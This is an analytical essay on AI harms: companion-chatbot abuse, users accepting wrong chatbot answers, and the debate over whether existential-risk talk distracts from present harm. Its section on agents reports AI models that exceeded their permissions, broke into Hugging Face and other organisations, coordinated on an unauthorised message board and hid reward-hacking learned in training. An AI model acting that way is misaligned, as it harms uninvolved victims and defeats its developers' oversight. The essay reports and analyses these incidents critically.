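The largest collection of harmful conversations with companion chatbots has the same weakness. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied Replika, an app that gives each user an artificial friend or romantic partner. They downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, from Replika's main forum on Reddit. This gave them 35,390 excerpts, many of them screenshots of conversations, from 10,149 users. They classed 29.3% of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour by the chatbot.

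| Type of behaviour | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing sexual advances after the user refused |
| Breaking the rules of a relationship | 25.9% | Changing the subject when a user mentioned a daughter who was being bullied |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | Telling a user that the French Open is a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure |
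| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Inviting the user over to smoke cannabis |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claiming to have filmed someone at home with a hidden camera |

Users chose which Replika conversations to post, and people seldom post dull ones, so the 29.3% doesn't measure how often Replika conversations in general were harmful. That figure may also be too high for the posted excerpts. Two researchers read a random sample of 2,000 excerpts and found harm in 454, or 22.7%. GPT-4o labelled the rest. The gap is too large to be sampling error, so GPT-4o probably applied the labels more freely than the researchers did.

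The researchers measured how well GPT-4o agreed with them using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4o scored 0.66. If both coders called a quarter of the excerpts harmful, for example, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, and a kappa of 0.66 would mean they actually agreed on about 87%. This is respectable, but thousands of the 35,390 excerpts could still be mislabeled.

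Even so, the excerpts establish that these things happened to many users, and with weak software, since almost the whole study period came before ChatGPT. Replika did not have to intend cruelty for its answer to anger a worried parent, who had apparently taken it for something that could care about a bullied child. Freire and colleagues call this habit "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Fluent, responsive text gives readers the impression of a mind behind it, and knowing that they are talking to a computer may not prevent this.

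The software's design can strengthen this impression. In *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that training an AI system to express fear, attachment or pain makes it better able to manipulate people, though she sees no compelling evidence that today's chatbots feel any of these. Some of the Replika excerpts fit her description. In one, the chatbot told a user to leave work early to spend more time with it.

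It is harder to tell whether companion chatbots make people unhappy in general. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, totaling 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% of the participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

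Participants who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than the others, with a coefficient of −0.48 after the researchers allowed for how intensively people used the service and for factors such as age. Heavier use by itself went with higher well-being. To see how the two fit together, the researchers added a term for the combination. Leaving out the other factors, their estimate was

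change in well-being = 0.30 × I − 0.40 × C − 0.31 × I × C

Here I is the intensity of use, and C is 1 for someone who mainly wants companionship and 0 for anyone else. For people who came for other reasons, each extra unit of intensity goes with a gain of 0.30. For those seeking companionship, whom one might expect a companion to help most, the gain is 0.30 − 0.31, or practically nothing.

This survey questioned people only once, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek company from a chatbot. People with fewer close friends were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, partly addresses this problem. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later engagement, engagement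 at the start had no significant direct link with well-being at the end.

They did find an indirect link through time spent with other people. Users who engaged one standard deviation more intensively with chatbots spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation more of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a very small loss in well-being, about 0.02 standard deviations. The follow-up survey also measured chatbot use and time with people at the same moment, so we can't tell from it whether people saw their friends less because they used chatbots, or used chatbots because they were already seeing their friends less.

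Users mostly praise their companions. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) found that 82% of users described the relationship's effect on them in only positive terms, compared with 25% of non-users asked about such relationships. A group of current users would leave out people who were hurt and left, but it would be wrong to dismiss everyone who remained. Together, these studies give good evidence of serious harm to some people but weak evidence of harm to the average user.

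The most serious allegations concern deaths. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic attachment to one of its chatbots. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle that suit and several similar ones. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide, and OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused it.

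Because the case settled, no court decided whether the chatbot caused the harm. We also can't know from a single case what would have happened if the boy had never used it. But a company can be at fault for its chatbot's responses to a distressed child whether or not the chatbot understands the conversation.

### Wrong answers that people accept

A chatbot can also mislead people who have no emotional attachment to it but treat it as an authority. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because a 10-cent ball would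 mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

Some participants had to work alone. Others could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when its answers were wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

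Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Across the three experiments, participants accepted the AI's wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to the Ars Technica article quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. When the researchers offered money for correct answers and told participants after each puzzle whether they had been right, participants rejected bad advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

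The results don't show that people would be better off without the chatbot. If it gives the right answer with probability r, the expected change in a user's score, in percentage points, is

25r − 15(1 − r) = 40r − 15

This is positive when r is above 37.5%, and current chatbots answer such puzzles correctly far more often than that. The danger is that when the chatbot is wrong, the user, now more confident, has no reason to check.

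Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser seems to depend on whether they find out it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

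When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the wrong one persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Participants generally started with a lot of trust in the chatbots and lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In another of the experiments, participants followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

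Feedback worked much better here than in Shaw and Nave's experiments, probably because people easily learn to ignore an adviser that is always wrong. It is harder to know when to ignore one that, like real chatbots, is right about some puzzles and wrong about others. On the other hand, Jones and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. In a preliminary test, people choosing between two options got 47% of them right, no better than tossing a coin, so accepting advice was often sensible.

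Both sets of experiments show what happens when an AI system is wrong far more often than users would normally expect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people became less willing to admit ignorance after receiving AI advice, but it has the same limitation because its questions were designed so that the advice was almost always wrong. The effect of usually reliable advice remains untested.

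None of these effects requires the chatbot to think. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a hidden instruction determined what the chatbot said, and users then adopted its mistake. But skill at arguing matters. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot was much more persuasive than a message that only stated its answer. A system that can invent a plausible argument for any side it has to defend will mislead more people than one that can only assert things.

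### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

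METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

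Anthropic made a similar admission on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that two named Claude models and an unreleased one had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The earliest test took place in April. Harmful code from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

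Most of this information comes from the companies, which had little to gain by inventing such incidents. But outsiders can't tell how many other incidents the companies missed, or how fully they described the ones they reported. The Hugging Face case is the best established, because the victim noticed it first and people outside OpenAI examined the records.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal explains that case without assuming that the machines have a will of their own. During training, some models cheated without being caught and were rewarded, so they learned to cheat and hide it more often. OpenAI then gave agents with these habits impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment, and switched off the safeguards it uses in commercial products. The agents applied what they had learned, including methods that human hackers have used for decades.

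This account of where the behaviour came from is believable, but less reassuring than the essay suggests. The essay points out that every prominent incident arose while developers were testing the limits of their models, and compares this to test flights that push an aircraft until something breaks. Hugging Face, however, hadn't agreed to take part in the test, and the damage was real. The incident also shows that the developers misjudged how far their model could go.

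The essay also objects to the word "misalignment", the usual term for AI behaviour that departs from what people want. It argues that researchers apply the word both to models that obey harmful instructions and to models that disobey harmless ones, as though all people wanted the same thing. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the Hugging Face case less clear, since the agents did things that their instructions ruled out and that no one involved wanted.

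These incidents are therefore present-day harms with identifiable victims. They also resemble the loss of control that many people dismissed as speculation in 2023, because agents pursued a goal by forbidden means, worked together and concealed what they were doing. The loss was local and OpenAI ended it, whereas existential risk concerns a loss that people could never reverse. The incidents alone do not establish that larger risk, but worries about losing control no longer rest only on thought experiments.

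### Whether capability is all that matters

Many people conclude from cases like these that we should ask what AI systems can do and set aside whether they have minds. Virginia Dignum, a professor who works on responsible AI, called AI consciousness a red herring in the Guardian in early 2026, as *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* notes. The Breakthrough Journal essay makes the same point under the heading "Capabilities, Not Consciousness". Its authors doubt that AI is close to being conscious or having interests of its own, but they point out that software can do terrible damage without either.

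The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. How much damage a system does depends on what it can do, what it has access to, and what people ask or allow it to do.
2. None of these depends on whether the system has experiences.
3. Therefore we can assess and reduce the damage without deciding whether it has them.

There is also a practical reason to keep the two questions apart. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that tests alone can't determine whether a system is conscious, because people must interpret the results and can always dispute the interpretation. A safety rule that depended on the answer might never come into force.

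This argument is convincing about consciousness, and nothing in the cases above counts against it, but it doesn't extend to thinking. Thinking, in the sense of using internal representations to reason and plan, is part of what a system can do, so it belongs among the capabilities in the first step and can't be set aside along with experience.

Whether a system thinks matters most when we want to predict how it will behave in a situation nobody has tried yet. Two agents may behave identically until their developer blocks the one way they have learned to get around a restriction. An agent that only repeats what worked before will then fail, which solves the developer's problem. An agent that has a representation of its goal and the obstacles in the way may look for another route, which the developer will also have to block.

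In a harmless example, the taxi model of Vafa and colleagues performed poorly once the researchers closed a few roads, because its street map was faulty. An agent that represented a computer network accurately would cope better with blocked routes. That ability would be useful to the agent's owner, but dangerous if the agent were not working for that owner.

METR's finding about the agents' aim has similar practical consequences. If the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers, moving the answers elsewhere would remove the reason for a similar attack. If they were trying to work out how the scoring program worked, they might attack any system that held information about it. In Dennett's terms, treating the agents as if they had that aim is worthwhile because it helps us predict what they will do, even if we haven't decided whether the aim is real in any deeper sense.

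Research on internal representations can help prevent harm without implying anything about feelings. *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies* (Fernando, 2026) describes an experiment in which a pattern that Anthropic associates with fear became more active in Claude as a user reported taking larger doses of a painkiller. Fernando compares this to food-related patterns that become active when someone mentions Paris, which doesn't make the model hungry. But he accepts that such patterns can help researchers predict harmful actions and steer a model away from them.

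A defender of the capability view can reply that whether an agent plans or imitates will often make no difference in practice. An agent that has learned thousands of human hacking methods may find one that works in almost any situation, without planning anything new. Either way, the immediate remedies are to secure the test environment properly and give agents less access. The Breakthrough Journal essay describes the agents as applying and combining familiar tactics in new contexts, but much human planning consists of that too, so the essay's explanation does not settle whether the agents were planning.

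Researchers could test the difference directly in a sealed environment. They could block every method that appears in an agent's training and see whether it gives up, repeats the blocked methods or finds a new one. A company deciding how much access to give its next model would find the result more useful than a verdict on whether the model has a mind.

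## The argument that talk of thinking machines distracts from present harm

Critics of existential-risk talk often say that it distracts from the harm AI is already doing, but they rarely explain how. Taken together, their essays and interviews suggest an argument in five steps.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. People mistake fluent text for thought. | Whether people see thought in the text is empirical. Whether they are mistaken depends partly on what "thinking" means. |
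| 2. They extrapolate from thinking machines to superintelligence. | Empirical |
| 3. The imagined machine replaces the companies as the responsible party. | Conceptual, if the claim is that a thinking machine would relieve its makers of responsibility. Empirical, if the claim is that people will treat it that way. |
| 4. Journalists, experts, funders and legislators turn to superintelligence. | Empirical |
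| 5. Present harms get less attention than they would have had otherwise. | Empirical, and about cause and effect |

Steps 1 to 3 connect the distraction hypothesis to the debate over thinking. Steps 4 and 5 could be true whether or not LLMs think, and some critics rely only on those two steps.

### From fluent text to superintelligence

Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors used the early steps of this argument in their March 2023 reply to the pause letter, published on the DAIR website. They wrote that exaggerated language makes people believe in a "sentient being" behind the text and "misattributes agency", when the builders should answer for it.

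Alex Hanna and Bender extended the argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They compared LLMs to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a stock answer to any question, and wrote that the models have no understanding of their text, "let alone the ability to reason". In their account, company laboratories publish unscientific reports of machine intelligence, people who fear extinction cite them, and regulators focus on imaginary scenarios. Meanwhile, AI contributes to wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care.

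Their complaint about secrecy was fair. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems that weren't in its training data, but outsiders couldn't check this because the company wouldn't describe the data. The statement that LLMs can't reason now looks wrong, since models solve unpublished mathematics problems and researchers can change a model's answer by changing an intermediate step that it doesn't write out. Step 1 is stronger when it concerns feelings, because a chatbot that reasons its way to an answer may still not care about the user.

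Step 2 has a timing problem, because the fear is older than chatbots and so can't have come from talking to them. Philip Ball, in an autumn 2026 essay for Prospect, traces it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Talking to a chatbot may still have persuaded many more people to take the idea seriously.

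Ball also objects to how the industry defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), typically as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person. He writes that its supporters tend to say no when asked whether this includes empathy. That leaves a collection of abilities that companies can measure and sell, which he considers meaningless as a description of human intelligence. He may be right, but even an arbitrary list of abilities can be a good guide to danger, since an agent doesn't need empathy to break into a computer network.

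### Who answers for what a machine does

An autumn 2026 essay in The Contrarian calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink". The writer Dan Davies uses this term for an arrangement that lets people pass responsibility along until it reaches something nobody can hold to account. The essay argues that discussion of what AI might decide to do displaces discussion of what its makers are choosing to do now.

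The essay's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. The essay accuses OpenAI of building a weapon, switching off the safety lock and firing it, then talking as if it had discovered a mysterious creature. It adds that the agents' messages read like conversations between hackers because developers had trained the models to reproduce that kind of language.

Leaving people out of a story can make a machine look more independent than it was. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, tells a story in which GPT-4 gets a person to solve an online test meant to keep out robots. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own documentation gives nearly the same account and omits the prompts and interventions of the people running the experiment.

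However, step 3 is wrong as a conceptual claim, because a machine having its own goals would not by itself relieve its makers of responsibility. Dogs have goals, and their owners still have to pay when they bite someone. A person who keeps a tiger bears more responsibility than one who keeps a rabbit, because tigers act on their own and are dangerous. A company that has publicly warned that its product could kill everyone will struggle to claim that it didn't foresee an accident.

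Talk of thinking machines could still affect whom people blame for harm. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same incident report, worded as "the agents decided to attack" for one and "the company's software attacked" for the other, and asking how much compensation the company owes. The Contrarian essay offers examples, which can't show that the wording has this effect.

Some people respond to the warnings in the opposite way. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* (Current Affairs, 2026) asks why private companies have so much power over the future. The Contrarian essay acknowledges that the latest alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, with a stalled bipartisan bill in Washington and new action by states and cities, but argues that they ask too little. One bill, for example, promises that Americans won't pay more because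 of new data centres, but does not address why so many are needed.

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, argues in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that the risk of superintelligence doesn't threaten current business models, because profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it wipes out humanity. This overlooks that governments might impose a pause, which would cost the companies money immediately, even if superintelligence never arrived. The argument works better against warnings that don't propose a binding rule.

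### Who gets heard

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main complaints. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another to develop AI, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion.

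Gebru made a similar complaint that month at RightsCon, a conference on digital rights. She called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI, and asked why anyone should trust those who had recently been praising its potential. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that focusing entirely on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

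Ball sees the same pattern in the events of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight, and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked how such people would know. According to the standfirst of Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

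The financial interest of people who work on AI models is a reason to check what they say, but not to dismiss it. They know things about the models that outsiders don't, although they have no special knowledge of how AI would affect wars, economies or governments. We would normally believe a tobacco executive who admitted that cigarettes kill, because the admission would be bad for business. People disagree about whether extinction warnings are bad for an AI company's business.

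### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Swoboda and colleagues turned the critics' case into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - it lets technology executives dominate debate on AI policy while they call for self-regulation;
   - it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
   - it leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
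2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with that harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

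One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the pause letter. His affiliation, which the paper discloses, is a good reason to examine the objections as closely as the argument itself, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong. The critics have interests too, since groups that work on present harms benefit when funders consider those harms urgent.

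On hype, Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the fear. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and the fear could also have contributed to the funding. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones, but it also pays for more products, which may add to the harm.

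They respond to the point about executives by saying that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and that executives have long dominated policy in other industries, usually by playing risks down. But a list of signatories doesn't show who got to meet ministers. The executives' existing power probably explains why they got those meetings, but not what they chose to discuss.

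The paper disputes the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future, citing Google's response in February 2024 when its Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate images. Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. This shows that a company will deal with a present harm once it becomes embarrassing, but not that it will raise the subject unprompted. The paper also mentions whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. A company could do that while its leaders talk about distant risks in public.

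The evidence on politicians comes mainly from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar harms in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms altogether, but they don't rule out that concern about catastrophic risk displaced some work on them. A legislature that passed seven laws on present harms might otherwise have passed ten. Even the vetoed bill took up legislators' time, because they had to debate and pass it. Newsom signed a narrower law on the same subject a year later, after the paper appeared.

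On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues deny that the four effects would necessarily cause significant distraction, but accept that they could cause some. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their effort removing toxic material from the training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. The conclusion of the formal argument is only that there is distraction, not how much, so Swoboda and colleagues concede part of it. The amount remains in dispute, and a philosophical analysis can't measure it.

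The formal version of the argument also leaves out the claim that people misattribute agency to machines. Someone could accept every objection in the paper and still believe, as Gebru and Bender do, that talk of digital minds lets companies avoid blame.

### Whether worries about AI compete

People who worry about extinction often reply that fears about AI reinforce one another. Most people who hear that a car's brakes might fail don't worry less about its airbags, and learning of a new danger from AI shouldn't make the familiar ones seem smaller. Survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi support this reply at the level of individual opinion.

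Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* (2023) quotes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who objected that the pause letter presented speculative risks and ignored versions of the same problems that were "already harming people". Narayanan has since said he was wrong to think that talk of speculative risks distracts from present harm. He thinks the camps focused on each have often helped each other in policy, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

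Institutions could still have to choose between priorities when individuals don't. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argue that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and money spent on one priority isn't available for another. They also write that today's models arguably have "a form of intelligence and understanding of the world", so their argument doesn't depend on denying that models think.

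Richards and colleagues also describe a conflict between remedies. If the aim is to prevent an uncontrollable AI, it makes sense to limit the open release of models, which lets anyone download and run them. But such limits could make it harder for outsiders to inspect the models and could protect large companies from competition. This is the critics' most concrete account of how concern about future AI could hinder work on present harms, because the remedies would conflict even if legislators had time for both problems. However, the conflict applies only to some policies. Both camps can support independent inspections or a duty to report incidents, and Richards and colleagues agree that nobody should put autonomous AI in the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

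Loi and colleagues think the two causes could support each other in theory, but not while longtermists control the priorities. They define longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If a trillion people will live in the future provided humanity survives, a project that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million has an expected benefit of a million lives, which almost no project for people alive today can match. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in such calculations are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and that the method has no good way to count a violation of someone's rights.

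Their criticism applies to people who reason this way. But someone who thinks, as Coxon does, that AI could kill everyone by 2030 can make the case without counting future generations. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, the same project has an expected benefit of 8,000 lives. That is still a lot, but a good programme against present harms could do comparable good.

Competition for attention may be strongest among the large risks. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) argues that the focus on extinction has diverted attention from catastrophes that people could cause by misusing AI. It cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war as a cause of extinction on the grounds that there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds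 of millions of people, but anyone who acted only on extinction risks would have to disregard it.

### Whether doom is good for business

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, gives the most detailed account of how companies could benefit. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers, which makes documented harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

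As evidence, he cites an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021, which listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. He also points to September 2023, when the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

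The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's explanation, but it also fits others. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between 2021 and September 2023 and would probably have changed any official list of risks. A politician who wanted to help European companies compete could have weakened the law without fearing extinction. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely and suggests that executives simply saw that the story worked.

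Other critics focus on sales and investment. Quanta Magazine suggests that frightening stories are better advertising than any a company could buy, because they leave the public in awe of what the product can do. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* reproduces a May 2026 comment in which Bender said the companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploitation of workers. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies* (2026), he asks the companies to stop posing as reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology and explain the benefits and drawbacks of their products, as other companies do.

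In September 2026, the newsletter Big Technology disputed the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians had responded to the latest warnings by calling for hearings and pauses. A pause would hurt AI companies just when they need rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. "If it's a marketing attempt," the newsletter concluded, "it's a massive failure." It added that speaking out is good marketing for the whistleblowers, who can expect podcast invitations and book deals, though this doesn't make their warnings false.

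Whether a company profits from warnings depends on amounts that nobody has measured. Suppose that a warning adds $10 billion to a company's valuation and that a pause would cost it $100 billion. The company gains only if the warning raises the chance of a pause by less than ten percentage points. The balance could easily have changed between 2023, when a compulsory pause seemed remote, and the autumn of 2026. It also matters who gives the warning. Big Technology is writing mainly about employees and Kayser-Bril about executives, so they could both be right.

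The Contrarian essay suggests that even a slowdown might suit certain companies by giving them more time to make money before they sell shares. That is possible, but if warnings help business by attracting investors and pauses help it by saving money, it is hard to imagine what company behavior would count against the theory.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, takes the statements by Coxon and Hubinger as good evidence that people at the laboratories mean what they say (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). He still thinks that a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. He doesn't show that the warnings caused the investment. But he is right that a sincere warning can help the company it is about, so proof of sincerity wouldn't refute the distraction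 hypothesis.

Whatever their motives, the companies have made themselves hard to believe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that if they tell people future AI could be vastly more powerful, the obvious response is to ask why they are racing to build it.

### The argument in reverse

Insisting that machines can't think might also distract people from some dangers, such as loss of control. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists this among the complaints that researchers worried about loss of control make about their critics. These researchers say that people who dismiss LLMs as "spicy autocorrect" haven't seriously considered what happens when developers build autonomous agents out of them. On this view, working only on present harms may do little good if a much larger disaster is coming.

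The reversed argument is that if LLMs only imitate text, they can't plan or pursue a goal, so stories about systems escaping control are fantasies and governments needn't prepare for them. The events of July 2026 challenge this reasoning. About 700 agents joined an attack that their developer hadn't authorised, and Hugging Face suffered the same damage whether they were planning or imitating. The Breakthrough Journal essay warns that critics have cited the overblown language about machine minds as a reason to dismiss the risk too.

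The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass people. He is right that a dispute over definitions doesn't make a system any less capable. But the improvement from each model to the next doesn't establish how long the trend will continue, so his conclusion needs evidence about that as well as common sense.

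Within weeks of the Nature editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) responded to it in *Nature and the Machines*. They quote its verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and consider this a serious failure of judgement, because influential institutions should ask what happens if they are mistaken, and Nature had not. If the editors were wrong and people listened to them, the result could be irreversible. This is a good reason not to silence the discussion, but it doesn't settle how much attention the discussion deserves, because neglecting present harms also has consequences, which identifiable people are already suffering.

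The reversed argument needs the same kind of evidence that its proponents demand from the other side. They would have to show that people who hear that LLMs can't think become less willing to guard against dangerous agents, and that governments do less as a result. Some of the best-known sceptics haven't become complacent. The Contrarian essay doesn't accept that LLMs are intelligent in any sense that involves intention and understanding, but it calls the Hugging Face attack a strong demonstration of a dangerous technology. Ball's list of real risks includes the disruption of essential internet services and help with building biological weapons.

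Quillette's *Terminators and Parrots* (2025) argues that both extremes misrepresent what current systems can do. Its own claim that LLMs can't handle complex planning or everyday reasoning shows how quickly such judgements go out of date.

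## Surveys and experiments on public belief and concern

Critics who say that talk of thinking machines distracts from present harm are claiming that ordinary people take chatbots for minds, blame the machine when they should blame its maker, and worry less about bias or fraud once they have heard about extinction. Researchers have tested some of these claims with surveys and experiments, and the results mostly don't support them.

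### Whether people think chatbots have minds

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of capacity that people may see in another mind: agency, which includes planning and communicating, and experience, which includes pain and pleasure. Freire and colleagues note that someone can credit a system with agency but not experience.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59 for states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and 12 for states related to experience, such as happiness and guilt.

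When the same people rated how conscious ChatGPT was, 57% chose a point above the lowest on the scale. But half of Colombatto and colleagues' participants answered 6 or less out of 100, and someone who answers 6 may only mean that they can't rule out consciousness, so such figures are easy to misread. The review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, for example, describes the public's attributions of consciousness to chatbots as high, partly because most Americans in one survey gave LLMs at least some.

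In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues report asking 825 American adults in May 2024 how likely AI systems were to have subjective experience. The median estimates were a 5% chance that some system already had it, 30% that one would by 2034 and 60% by 2100. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants talked with an AI that claimed to be sentient. Their average rating of its sentience rose from 9.5 to 15.1, still near the bottom of the scale, and they tended to take the claim as pretence.

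Averages can hide the people most at risk. In Colombatto and colleagues' study, ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness were about 4.5 points higher for each step up an eight-step scale of how often participants used companion apps such as Replika. The apps may encourage the belief that AI is conscious, or people who already hold that belief may be more drawn to the apps.

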